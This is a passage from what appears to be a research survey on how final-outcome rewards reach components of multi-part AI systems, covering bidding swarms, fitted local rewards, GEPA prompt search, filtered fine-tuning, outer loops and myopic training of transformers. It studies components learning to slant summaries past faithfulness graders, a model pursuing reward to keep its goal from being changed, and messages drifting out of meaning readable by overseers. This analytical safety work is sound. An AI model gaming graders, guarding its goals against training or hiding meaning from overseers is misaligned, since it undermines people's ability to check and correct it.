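Components can also pass credit to one another. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, train agents that bid for each turn. The highest bidder acts. Its bid, a number between 0 and 1, is also the share of the resulting value that goes back to the agent that acted before it. If $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $b_t$ the winning bid there, the agent that acts at that turn learns from the credit

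$$c_t = (1 - b_t)\left(r_t + b_{t+1}\, r_{t+1} + b_{t+1} b_{t+2}\, r_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

Suppose a searcher, a summarizer and an answerer act in that order, and the only reward is 1 for the final answer. If the answerer wins its turn with a bid of 0.6, it keeps 0.4 and passes 0.6 back to the summarizer. If the summarizer bid 0.3, it keeps 0.3 and passes 0.3 back to the searcher. The idea goes back to John Holland's bucket brigade, in which rules in a learning system passed their bids back to the rules that had acted before them.

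The next agent's bid has the same effect as $\gamma$. In the treatment example, if the environment awarded the local score during the run, the summarizer would learn to slant its summaries whenever the answerer's winning bid exceeded one third. A later component that bids high for its turn thus extends the horizon of the component before it. Xu and colleagues train the bids over an even longer horizon. They return to a turn that two agents both wanted, let the runner-up act instead, and run both versions to the end. They then make the bid that led to the higher total reward more likely.

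In a test in the game Minecraft, three agents (a Logger, a Miner and a Smith) had to work their way up to making an iron pickaxe. All versions of the method used the same training compute. The full method reached a mean episode reward of about 42. The reward was about 31 when random numbers replaced the bids in the credit calculation but real bids still decided who acted. It was about 15 when the agents took turns and learned from rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn.

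The drop from 42 to 31 isolates the effect of the credit rule, but it has two possible explanations. Learned bids may direct credit to the agents that deserve it, or they may just pass more credit back to earlier turns. Random bids average 0.5, so an agent receives, on average, an eighth of the value of a reward three turns away. Under the fixed discount in the turn-taking version, the agent receives about 86 percent of that value, yet that version did worst. Choosing who acts evidently mattered a great deal in this game, and a long horizon could not make up for a fixed order of turns.

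### Optimas: a local reward with the outcome inside

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each component its own reward function, which takes only that component's input and output. The system can then improve the summarizer without running the answerer each time. This training is less myopic than it looks, because the reward function's own training depends on the final result.

To build the summarizer's reward function, Optimas runs the system up to the summarizer and samples two candidate summaries. It lets the later components finish the run from each, averages the final rewards, and labels the summary with the higher average $y^+$ and the other $y^-$. Many such pairs train a language model with a small added output layer to produce a number $r_k(x_k, y_k)$ for component $k$, by minimizing

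$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\bigl(r_k(x_k, y_k^+) - r_k(x_k, y_k^-)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the same function that turned the summarizer's logit into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above the other. The goal is what Wu and colleagues call local–global alignment, which means that whenever the local reward ranks one output at least as high as another, the expected final reward does too.

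They prove that a perfect fit has this property, assuming that the probability of labelling one output as better is a logistic function of the difference between the two outputs' expected final rewards. The best-fitting local reward is then $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k]$, a positive constant times the expected final reward, so it reflects the final outcome even though it scores only one component's output. Adding the same constant to both outputs' rewards would make no difference, because it cancels in every comparison.

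In the treatment example, the pair's label would favour the slanted summary. With $\alpha = 1$, the fitted rewards would differ by 0.3, and the gradient for an undecided summarizer would be $0.25 \times 0.3 = +0.075$. That is larger than the 0.05 from adding the full outcome to the grader's score, because the reward no longer includes the grader's score for faithfulness. As with the earlier grader that includes the rest of the pipeline, the episode is one step long but the reward depends on what happens later.

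The estimate becomes outdated whenever a component changes. If the answerer learns to handle mixed evidence, the slant no longer helps, and the summarizer's reward function has to change too. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new pairs after each accepted update and refits the reward functions. It also keeps an update only if the whole system scores better on a validation set, a form of selection that needs no gradient. Wu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the process converges to a point where changing any single component while the others stay fixed cannot improve the result.

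Across five systems, the fitted reward functions picked the output with the higher expected final reward 78 percent of the time. A prompted GPT-4o judge with 20 examples did so 49.5 percent of the time, which is about chance. The judge's failure suggests that someone assessing a step on its own often can't see what helps later components. Wu and colleagues also found that one reward function in their question-answering system had come to favour short outputs, and the optimized prompt limited the component's output length. They trace this preference to the final metric, F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of the reference and penalizes extra ones.

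Optimas improved all five systems, by an average of 11.92 percent over the best competing method for each. Most of its changes were to prompts and settings. Only one system, which recommended products, had weights to train. Optimas reached 24.24 percent accuracy on it, compared with 21.89 percent for a plain policy gradient that used more than three times as much data. The test set had only 99 cases, so the difference is two or three recommendations. There is good evidence that fitted local rewards work for the method as a whole, but little evidence that they work for weight training.

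### What the outcome reward adds

Training on the final result is worthwhile mainly if it produces better systems than local scores alone. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. The system it studies answers questions about conversations too long for a language model to read at once. An extraction agent stores facts, a profile agent summarizes the user's preferences, and a retrieval agent finds the relevant memories and answers. Each agent has a local reward, and a correct final answer earns an outcome reward of 1. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, by conversation length in tokens.

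| Training | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| One agent at a time | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Together, local rewards only | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Together, outcome reward only | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Together, local rewards plus a uniform outcome reward | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Together, local rewards plus adaptive shares of the outcome | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

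Averaged over the three lengths, local rewards alone and the outcome reward alone both scored about 0.61. Adding a uniform outcome reward to the local rewards raised the score by about two points, and using adaptive shares instead raised it by almost six. Local rewards alone produced about 14 of the 20 points that separate the untrained system from the best one, so these figures suggest that dropping the outcome reward would lose some of the improvement but keep most of it.

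However, the local rewards in this experiment were based on unusually good information. The extraction agent is rewarded for how much of the evidence relevant to the later question it stored, so its reward reflects what the retrieval agent will need, even though it is computed without the answer. A grader without access to the question might have done considerably worse, which would have made the outcome reward look more valuable.

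To set the adaptive shares, Mao and colleagues rank a group of runs for each agent by local reward and again by outcome, then measure how well the two rankings agree. An agent whose rankings agree better gets a larger share of the outcome reward, and the three shares add up to 1. If the rankings agreed equally well for all three agents, each would get one third, which is the tipping point for the summarizer in the invented example. A summarizer whose best-scoring summaries led to worse answers would get less than one third if the other two agents' rankings agreed better, and would then keep to the faithful version. The most accurate scheme in the table therefore weakens the outcome reward's influence where it conflicts with local quality, but does not discourage preparation that leaves the local score unchanged.

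Local quality and final results conflicted little here. With adaptive shares, every agent also did better on its own local task than when trained on local rewards alone. The invented summarizer example shows what can happen when the two diverge, and how often they diverge in practice depends on the graders.

The balance can also change during training. Zhang reports that Moonshot's reward for the Kimi orchestrator adds two bonuses to task performance, one for useful parallel work and one for subtasks that finish. Moonshot gradually reduces both to zero so that the orchestrator cannot keep collecting them for pointless activity. Neither bonus measures faithfulness, but phasing out a faithfulness score in the same way would eventually remove the only incentive for the honest summary.

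### Why finer credit makes preparation easier to learn

The incentive to prepare comes from including the final outcome in a component's reward. In the treatment example, adding a shared team reward to the local score gives an expected gradient of +0.05 towards the slanted summary. An unbiased method such as C3 gives the same expected gradient when its credit replaces the shared reward. C3 does reduce the noise, which can determine whether a component learns anything when the effect is small.

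The answerer did 30 percentage points better after the slanted summary. With about 18 runs of each version, a gap that large would be twice its standard error. Most preparation probably has a smaller effect. If one wording leads to correct answers 70 percent of the time and another, with the same local score, 72 percent of the time, the same test needs about 4,100 runs of each. Under a shared reward, differences between questions and chance variation in the other components contribute to the noise in this comparison, and Zhang warns that the signal for each decision weakens further as runs grow longer. A system trained this way may never learn to use the better wording.

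Finer methods reduce the scatter in several ways. Comparing messages from the same point in a run removes variation due to the question and the earlier steps. Averaging the scores of several continuations reduces variation from the later steps. A critic or a fitted local reward can learn a general pattern from thousands of questions, such as that this answerer does better with short sentences, and apply it immediately to the next summary. If the estimate is accurate, every update reflects a two-point advantage that would otherwise have taken thousands of runs to detect.

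Poor credit assignment therefore offers some accidental protection against subtle preparation for later components, but little against preparation that greatly raises the final score. Engineers have good reasons to improve credit assignment, since the same noise keeps components from learning to do their own jobs well. As they improve it, jointly trained components will learn more about what helps their successors, including things that no grader of the individual steps would notice.

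## Ways the final score reaches components without a gradient

Credit assignment gives a training algorithm a direction in which to move a component's weights, but the final score can also shape a component that receives no gradient from it, even one whose weights never change. This happens whenever builders try several variants of the component and keep those associated with better final results. A reward path is any route by which the outcome reward influences what a component becomes, including both gradients and this kind of selection.

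### Prompts revised against the final result

A prompted component's behaviour depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and a prompt optimizer changes only the prompt. DSPy, a Python library for building pipelines, does this by adding examples. It runs the whole system on training questions, keeps the runs with high final scores, and copies each component's inputs and outputs from those runs into that component's prompt. Suppose the answerer gets the Sydney Opera House question right when the summary is "Jørn Utzon came from Denmark" and wrong when it is "Jørn Utzon was a Dane from Copenhagen". Only the first summary becomes an example, and the summarizer will tend to copy its wording. MIPRO, as Lee and colleagues describe it, searches over instructions and examples together, using a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well.

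TextGrad revises prompts using written criticism of the final answer. If the criticism is that the answer should name a country, the summarizer's prompt may gain an instruction to state countries explicitly. The prompt then reflects what the answerer needs, although neither component has received a gradient.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written criticism with evolutionary search. GEPA picks one component at a time and runs the system on a few training questions. A language model then reads the component's prompt, the record of the runs, the scores and any written feedback. It identifies what the component did well or badly and writes a new prompt. GEPA reruns the same questions and discards the new prompt unless the average score rises. If the score does rise, GEPA adds the new version of the system to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set. It usually picks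 the next version to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation question, so that it does not keep revising a single early success. At the end it returns the version with the highest average validation score.

One test of GEPA used a system with four prompted components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the score from 42.33 to 62.33 with a budget of 6,871 runs. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several runs on the same question, reached 43.33 with 24,000 runs. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the system started at 38.00 and reached 58.00 with MIPRO's second version, 62.33 with TextGrad and 69.00 with GEPA. GRPO beat GEPA on one of the six benchmarks, a mathematics competition for which the system had only one component.

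The first summarizer began with a one-line prompt to turn a question and some passages into a summary. After the search, its prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini contained instructions to include connecting names, dates and places that help the system write follow-up queries, to lay a factual foundation for the components that produce the answer, and not to form a final answer itself. These instructions explicitly direct the summarizer to prepare for later components, which a grader that checked only whether the summary agreed with the passages would not have rewarded.

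The Qwen3 prompt for the second summarizer goes further. It calls for all the supporting information the question requires, "even if it is not explicitly stated in the input", and for inferences from background knowledge where the passages have gaps. A grader of faithfulness would probably mark such summaries down, as it did the slanted summary in the treatment example. However, GEPA keeps or rejects a prompt as a whole, so this instruction may have survived alongside others that raised the score. In the GPT-4.1 Mini system, by contrast, the second summarizer ended with its original prompt.

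This experiment used feedback from the evaluator in addition to the final score. On HotpotQA, the feedback listed the relevant documents that the system still had to find at each stage, which probably made it easier to write prompts that served later stages.

GEPA changes prompts and leaves every weight alone, so a component whose model is frozen can still adapt to the final score through its prompt. This adaptation may persist even when the model is replaced. Prompts that GEPA had optimized with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six benchmarks by nine points.

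Builders can read a prompt, unlike weights, but they may not be able to predict its effect by reading it. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the objective and had GEPA search for additions that lowered the score without contradicting the task. It found a prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition problems fell from 76 to 10 percent, because the model ended most responses with the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

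### Imitating the runs that ended well

Filtered fine-tuning changes weights only by imitation. Builders run the system many times, keep the runs with good final results, and train each component to reproduce its own outputs from those runs. SiriuS works this way and also retries failed questions with feedback from an additional agent. The summarizer's loss measures only how closely its outputs match the kept summaries, so someone who inspected that training step alone would see ordinary supervised learning on a single component, with no outcome reward.

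The outcome enters through the choice of data. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\pi_\theta(y)$ again be the probability that the summarizer writes $y$. Before its weights have moved, the average imitation gradient over the kept runs is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid R = 1\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\, R\right]}{\Pr(R = 1)}$$

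The numerator is the policy gradient for the outcome reward. The denominator is the system's success rate, which changes only the size of the step. The same holds for every other component. The probability of a whole run is a product with one factor for each component's output, so its logarithm is a sum, and a component with its own weights affects only its own terms. Training each component separately to imitate its part of the successful runs therefore moves the whole system along the policy gradient.

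In the treatment example, the answerer is right 50 percent of the time after a faithful summary and 80 percent after a slanted one. If the summarizer writes each kind equally often, 1,000 runs produce 250 right answers from faithful summaries and 400 from slanted ones. Filtering keeps these 650 runs, of which about 62 percent have slanted summaries, and a summarizer that learns to match this mixture will slant its summaries at the same rate. Each further round of sampling and filtering multiplies the odds of a slanted summary by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After five rounds, the summarizer slants about 91 percent of its summaries, although it has never received a reward for slanting them.

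Training on the kept runs exactly matches the policy gradient only for the first step after sampling. As the weights change, those runs no longer represent what the component would write, and further training on them moves the component towards the mix of outputs they contain. Plain filtering also lacks a baseline, so its estimate of the gradient direction is usually noisier for the same number of runs.

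In his exchange with Ngo, Hubinger defended imitation on the grounds that nobody evaluates the consequences of an imitator's output. That defence does not cover filtered fine-tuning, because the filter selects runs by those consequences. Builders could add a second filter and keep only runs in which the summary also got a high local score. This would remove the slanted summaries if the grader noticed the omission. But among summaries with equal local scores, the data would still contain more of those that helped the answerer.

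### Outer loops

An outer loop treats a whole training process as one trial and compares the results of several trials. Hyperparameter search uses the comparison to choose settings such as the learning rate, and model selection uses it to choose which trained versions to keep. Population-based training does both during training. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, then slightly changes every learner's settings.

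*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested what such a loop does to a myopic learner. An earlier version, presented at a 2019 workshop as *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues), used the example of content recommendation. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by changing its users until their clicks are easier to predict. The 2020 paper calls an incentive of the second kind hidden if the learner would not learn to follow it more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had.

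Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learner used a policy gradient with $\gamma = 0$, so it should learn to defect, and without an outer loop it almost always did. When the researchers added population-based training, with the rewards and inner learning rule unchanged, many agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections. Cooperation here corresponds to a component lowering its own local score so that the next step goes better.

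A second test used supervised learning. The learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. This adds a little over 0.25 to the error now but removes the first number's whole variance from the error at the next step. Learners trained with an outer loop often made this trade, while those trained the ordinary way did not.

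One explanation is that the outer loop judges learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. This doesn't explain why population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, using only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier move. They ran a control for each explanation. An outer loop that used a policy gradient on the summed reward produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step, which supports the first explanation. For the second, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent came to cooperate most of the time. This required a favourable start,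 including one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

The correlation matters for composite systems because it does not depend on a final score. Suppose engineers compare whole pipelines by adding up the components' local scores. A searcher that scores slightly lower but makes the summarizer's work much easier raises the total, so its pipeline ranks higher. An outer loop could therefore favour preparation even if it used only local scores.

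Their remedy, context swapping, trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, although populations of ten with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

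Context swapping failed in a more elaborate simulation, in which recommendations changed both the users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster, and swapping hardly reduced the change. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable once the copies of the environment have diverged, because the best behaviour may then differ between them. Swapping is also hard to apply to a pipeline, because the answer that follows a summary is produced in the same run. Moving the summarizer to another pipeline after the run would therefore come too late to separate it from the benefit.

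These agents were tiny, and in the prisoner's dilemma the whole policy was a single number. The experiments show that an outer loop can undo myopic training, but not how often this happens in systems built from language models. Hubinger published code that reproduces parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the original researchers, applies the test to language models. A commenter objected that a language model that cooperates may only be simulating a character who would cooperate. One suggested answer was to test the model on material far from its training data, such as an invented language. A replication with an outer loop around a pipeline of language models would be more informative, but none seems to have been published.

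A fixed habit can be enough for a component to survive selection by results. But planning has an advantage when the later components keep changing, because a component that can predict which outputs will work with the new answerer can adapt without another round of selection. An outer loop that spans many such changes would therefore favour planning, as long as the predictions are accurate and planning requires little extra computation.

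### Developers as a slow outer loop

Developers run an outer loop by hand when they try a new planner, compare the system's benchmark scores and keep the better version. This process can select a planner whose wording suits the searcher, even if each component was trained entirely locally.

A single comparison of this kind can favour the better option even when it is too noisy to show a real difference. Suppose a developer tests the two wordings from the earlier example, with success rates of 70 and 72 percent, on 300 separate runs each. The difference is about half its standard error, which is too small to be statistically significant. Yet a developer who always keeps the wording with the higher score will keep the better one about 70 percent of the time. Over dozens of such decisions the preference adds up, even though nobody decided that the planner should help the searcher.

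### How strongly each route selects

The strength of selection depends on which variants are available as well as on the amount of data. In the treatment example, one round of filtered fine-tuning with 1,000 runs raises the summarizer's share of slanted summaries from 50 to about 62 percent. Five rounds of 200 runs each use the same amount of data but raise it to about 91 percent. If a developer or a prompt optimizer already has two finished versions, one always faithful and one always slanted, and tests each on 500 runs, it will almost certainly choose the slanted one, raising the share from 50 to 100 percent in one decision.

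Choosing among finished versions can strongly affect a habit that already differs between them, but it can affect very little else. Choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information ($\log_2 8 = 3$), however many runs are used to compare them. Filtering 1,000 runs involves 1,000 separate decisions about what to keep, and these can favour small differences in wording that no finished version shows consistently. Counting decisions understates what prompt optimizers can do, because a language model can read the record of a failed run and propose a helpful change directly.

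The comparison between GEPA and GRPO comes closest to a measurement. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 runs, depending on the benchmark, while GRPO had 24,000. Most of GEPA's runs were used only to choose among versions, and it needed 79 to 737 training runs to reach its best results. But a higher final score can also come from components that just do their own jobs better. No one appears to have measured how much preparation each route produces in the same system from the same number of runs, and there seem to be no figures for the choices developers make by hand.

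Closing every reward path would still not guarantee a myopic component. Training may favour long-term goals because they are simpler. For example, "help users get correct answers" is simpler than the same goal with a time limit. Hubinger has also described a less direct way this could happen, in which a component whose goal differs slightly from its reward might score better if it cared about the future, because it would then pursue the reward during training to keep its goal from being changed. In that case, a purely local score could by itself select for components that care about the future.

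## Components that prepare the ground for later ones

A component prepares the ground for later ones when it changes its output to help them, even though this leaves its own local score unchanged or lowers it. An open reward path makes such preparation possible, but a better final score does not show that it happened.

A component can have the same effect just by doing its own task well. A summarizer whose grader rewards accuracy will become more accurate, so the answerer will make fewer mistakes. The summarizer would have written the same summaries even if there had been no answerer.

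Co-adaptation is also easy to confuse with preparation. Components have co-adapted when training makes them work better with each other than with equally good replacements. This can happen without preparation, because all the adjustment may be in the receiving component, as when an answerer learns that its summarizer always puts the decisive fact last. A planner that learns to spell out names to help the searcher is preparing, but it may not have co-adapted, since its plans may suit any other searcher just as well.

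A component can help later ones by preparing for them or simply by doing its own task well. To separate the two, an experimenter can retrain the component without any reward from later steps and measure how much of the help remains. Researchers have done this most carefully within single language models.

### Token positions as components

A transformer processes a text position by position. At each position it computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers, and uses the last one to predict the next token. A mechanism called attention lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones. Each position therefore resembles a component whose local score is the accuracy of its own prediction and whose hidden states are an output for later positions.

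Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used this structure to ask whether early positions prepare for later ones. All positions share the same weights, but for the analysis they gave each position $i$ its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

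These terms fill half of a square table with a row for each position and a column for each loss. The diagonal terms ($j = i$) adjust a position to improve its own prediction, and the off-diagonal terms ($j > i$) adjust it to improve later ones. A text with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an early hidden state might help with later predictions. In pre-caching, the off-diagonal terms have trained the model to prepare for later predictions by computing something irrelevant to the present one. With breadcrumbs, the model does not prepare, but the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to serve later ones.

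Their training method, myopic descent, removes the off-diagonal terms. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer influence how the model learns to compute those states. Under certain assumptions, the method settles on weights $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

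This means if all earlier positions keep using $\tilde\theta$, no other weights would make better predictions at the present position. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which real networks don't have, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee the result for them. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model can reach. If the gap is close to zero, breadcrumbs are enough to reach nearly the lowest possible loss.

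### A task that calls for preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which preparation is very useful. At position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is useless at position $n$, because the sum covers only earlier numbers. But if the model computes it there anyway, later positions only have to add the results. Without this preparation, a two-layer transformer has to compute ten sines at once in its last layer. The table gives the losses, divided by $p$ to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

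| Probability $p$ that the sum is needed | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary training nearly solved the task. At $p = 0.01$, about 90 percent of the sines never contribute to any answer ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), yet the ordinarily trained model still learned to compute them in advance. Linear readouts of the hidden states confirmed this by showing that, after the first layer, the state at each position contained the sine of its own number but not those of earlier numbers. Preparation that is rarely useful can evidently develop when it places little burden on the component.

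Wu and colleagues padded the numbers in multiplication problems with zeros to a fixed length. Predicting another padding zero is trivial, so any useful computation at those positions is preparation for later positions. With longer padding, the ordinary model became more accurate, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 percent, probably in part because the extra zeros made the relevant digits harder to find.

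### How much language models prepare

The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved about 94 percent of that reduction from breadcrumbs alone.

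They also estimated how much preparing for later predictions worsens the present one. Another model used the ordinary model's stored hidden states but was trained only to make its own predictions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparation raised the ordinary model's loss on present predictions by only about 0.02.

In Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million upwards and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. These models had already undergone ordinary training before the experimenters continued training them with one method or the other, so the gap may partly reflect how hard it is to unlearn existing preparation. There seems to be no published measurement of the gap for larger models.

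The gap between ordinary and myopic training depends on more than model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found losses of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76, which is six times the one for GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from their stricter version of myopic training, which also prevents later losses from training the weights that convert earlier hidden states into the form that attention uses. The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, so the missing preparation must have mattered for something else.

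Rofin and colleagues identified another effect that can be mistaken for pre-caching, which they call circuit sharing. Because every position uses the same weights, a computation that is useful at one position also appears at others. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, they traced the training signal for squares that did not affect the next legal move. Weight sharing appeared to contribute more to the model's record of these squares than pre-caching did, although the confidence intervals just overlapped. The same confusion can arise in a composite system where one model plays every role. A summary that seems tailored to the answerer may instead reflect habits the model learned while answering.

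Finding information about future tokens in a hidden state is also weak evidence of preparation. Rofin and colleagues measured how much removing each feature in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, changed later predictions compared with the next-token prediction. The features with the largest relative effect on later predictions were less useful for reading off tokens up to five places ahead. The researchers concluded that this information about future tokens comes mainly from breadcrumbs.

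Preparation and prediction compete to some extent. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave each token two processing steps, one to store information for later and one to predict. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But the change also adds computation, and the improvement was about 0.02 at every size when compared with a control that had the same extra computation and permanent memory but did not separate the two jobs. The larger improvement in bigger models therefore seems to come from the extra computation, while combining the two jobs raised the loss by a small and roughly constant amount.

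Studies of larger models have mostly looked for planning rather than measured the gap. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) searched Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for internal representations of a future word that cause the model to produce it and also shape the words before it. For example, a representation of "accountant" can make the model write "an" instead of "a". This ability increased with size, but even large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that signs of planning for rhymes increased with size in three model families, though their strength varied between architectures. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models looked only a few tokens ahead when generating strings from a formal grammar, but much further ahead in path-finding problems.

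A model can plan this way without preparing in the sense used here. If "accountant" is likely to follow, "an" is the best prediction of the next token, and a purely local score would reward it. These findings show that models can represent later steps, an ability that joint training could use, but not that a model accepts a worse present output to improve a later one.

### Jointly trained retrieval pipelines

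Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents from a search system before it answers. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) jointly trained such a pipeline with a method they call MMOA-RAG. A query rewriter turns the user's question into one or more sub-questions, and a frozen retriever finds ten documents. A selector then chooses among them, and a generator writes the answer. A single eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is trained to serve as the rewriter, selector and generator.

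Each of the three roles first learned its task separately, by imitating examples. Joint training then gave them all the same reward, the F1 score of the final answer, with no discount for earlier steps. Small local penalties discouraged more than four sub-questions, duplicate or badly formatted document numbers, and overlong answers. No local score measured whether a sub-question was well written or whether a selected document was relevant.

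The table compares F1 scores on three sets of questions. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several documents, while AmbigQA usually needs only one search. In the middle two rows, reinforcement learning trained only one early module, and the generator had learned by imitation.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three modules tuned singly by imitation | 44.69 | 42.97 | 46.71 |
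| Reinforcement learning for a query rewriter only | 46.32 | 44.17 | 45.92 |
| Reinforcement learning for a document filter only | 44.54 | 43.29 | 45.76 |
| Joint training of all three modules | 48.29 | 46.40 | 48.59 |

Joint training gave the best result on every dataset, and leaving any module out of it lowered the scores. These results do not show how much of the gain came from earlier modules preparing the ground for later ones, because the generator also learned from the quality of its own answers. On AmbigQA, scores fell most when the generator was left out.

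A module tuned on its own can lower the whole system's score. Adding a selector to the rewriter and generator lowered the HotpotQA score from 45.00 to 44.69 when the modules were tuned separately, but raised it slightly, from 47.94 to 48.29, when they were trained jointly.

One example shows how joint training changed what the early modules did. The question was what the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team's current conference was called from 1988 to 1996. Before joint training, the rewriter produced a single sub-question about the team's current conference. None of the ten retrieved documents contained the answer, the selector kept eight of them, and the generator gave the wrong name. After joint training, the rewriter added a second sub-question, "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996". The retriever then found an article that gave the old name, the North Atlantic Conference. The selector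 kept only that article, and the generator answered correctly.

The new sub-question is poor on its own because it does not identify the conference, and a grader of clear questions might mark it down. But its wording matched the article closely enough for this retriever, so it is a plausible case of preparation. The selector's change has a simpler explanation. The selector had been trained to imitate examples that labelled a document as useful if it shared any significant word with the question or the answer, which taught it to keep too many documents. Choosing the one relevant document is better by almost any standard. Chen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it cannot show how common either change was.

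They also replaced the retriever after training, which provides some evidence about co-adaptation. With the original retriever, MMOA-RAG led the best competing method by 1.8 to 2.7 F1 points, depending on the dataset. With one replacement the lead shrank to between 0.3 and 0.7 points, and with another to between 0.4 and 1.4. The lead may have shrunk because the rewriter had become fitted to the original retriever. But the replacements were better retrievers, and scores rose for nearly all the methods, so a good rewriter may also have had fewer failures left to prevent. A test with replacements only as good as the original would distinguish these explanations.

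*Towards AI Search Paradigm* describes a larger search system that uses MMOA-RAG to align its modules with answer quality. Joint training on this scale is still unusual. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of systems that carry out long research tasks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) judged that training a whole hierarchy end to end was not yet practical. Most researchers trained one planner with a few basic tools, planning to put it in a larger system later. A planner that had co-adapted to those tools might lose some of its advantage after the move.

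Li and colleagues also criticize training on preferences between individual steps because its credit assignment is "inherently myopic", meaning that it cannot attribute a later failure to an earlier search. Builders of these systems consider this myopia a defect, although some safety proposals count it as protection.

### Drift in the messages

When the component that writes a message and the component that reads it are both trained on the same final outcome, the message's wording can lose its ordinary meaning. The reward depends on what the reading component does with the message, so only that component has to understand it.

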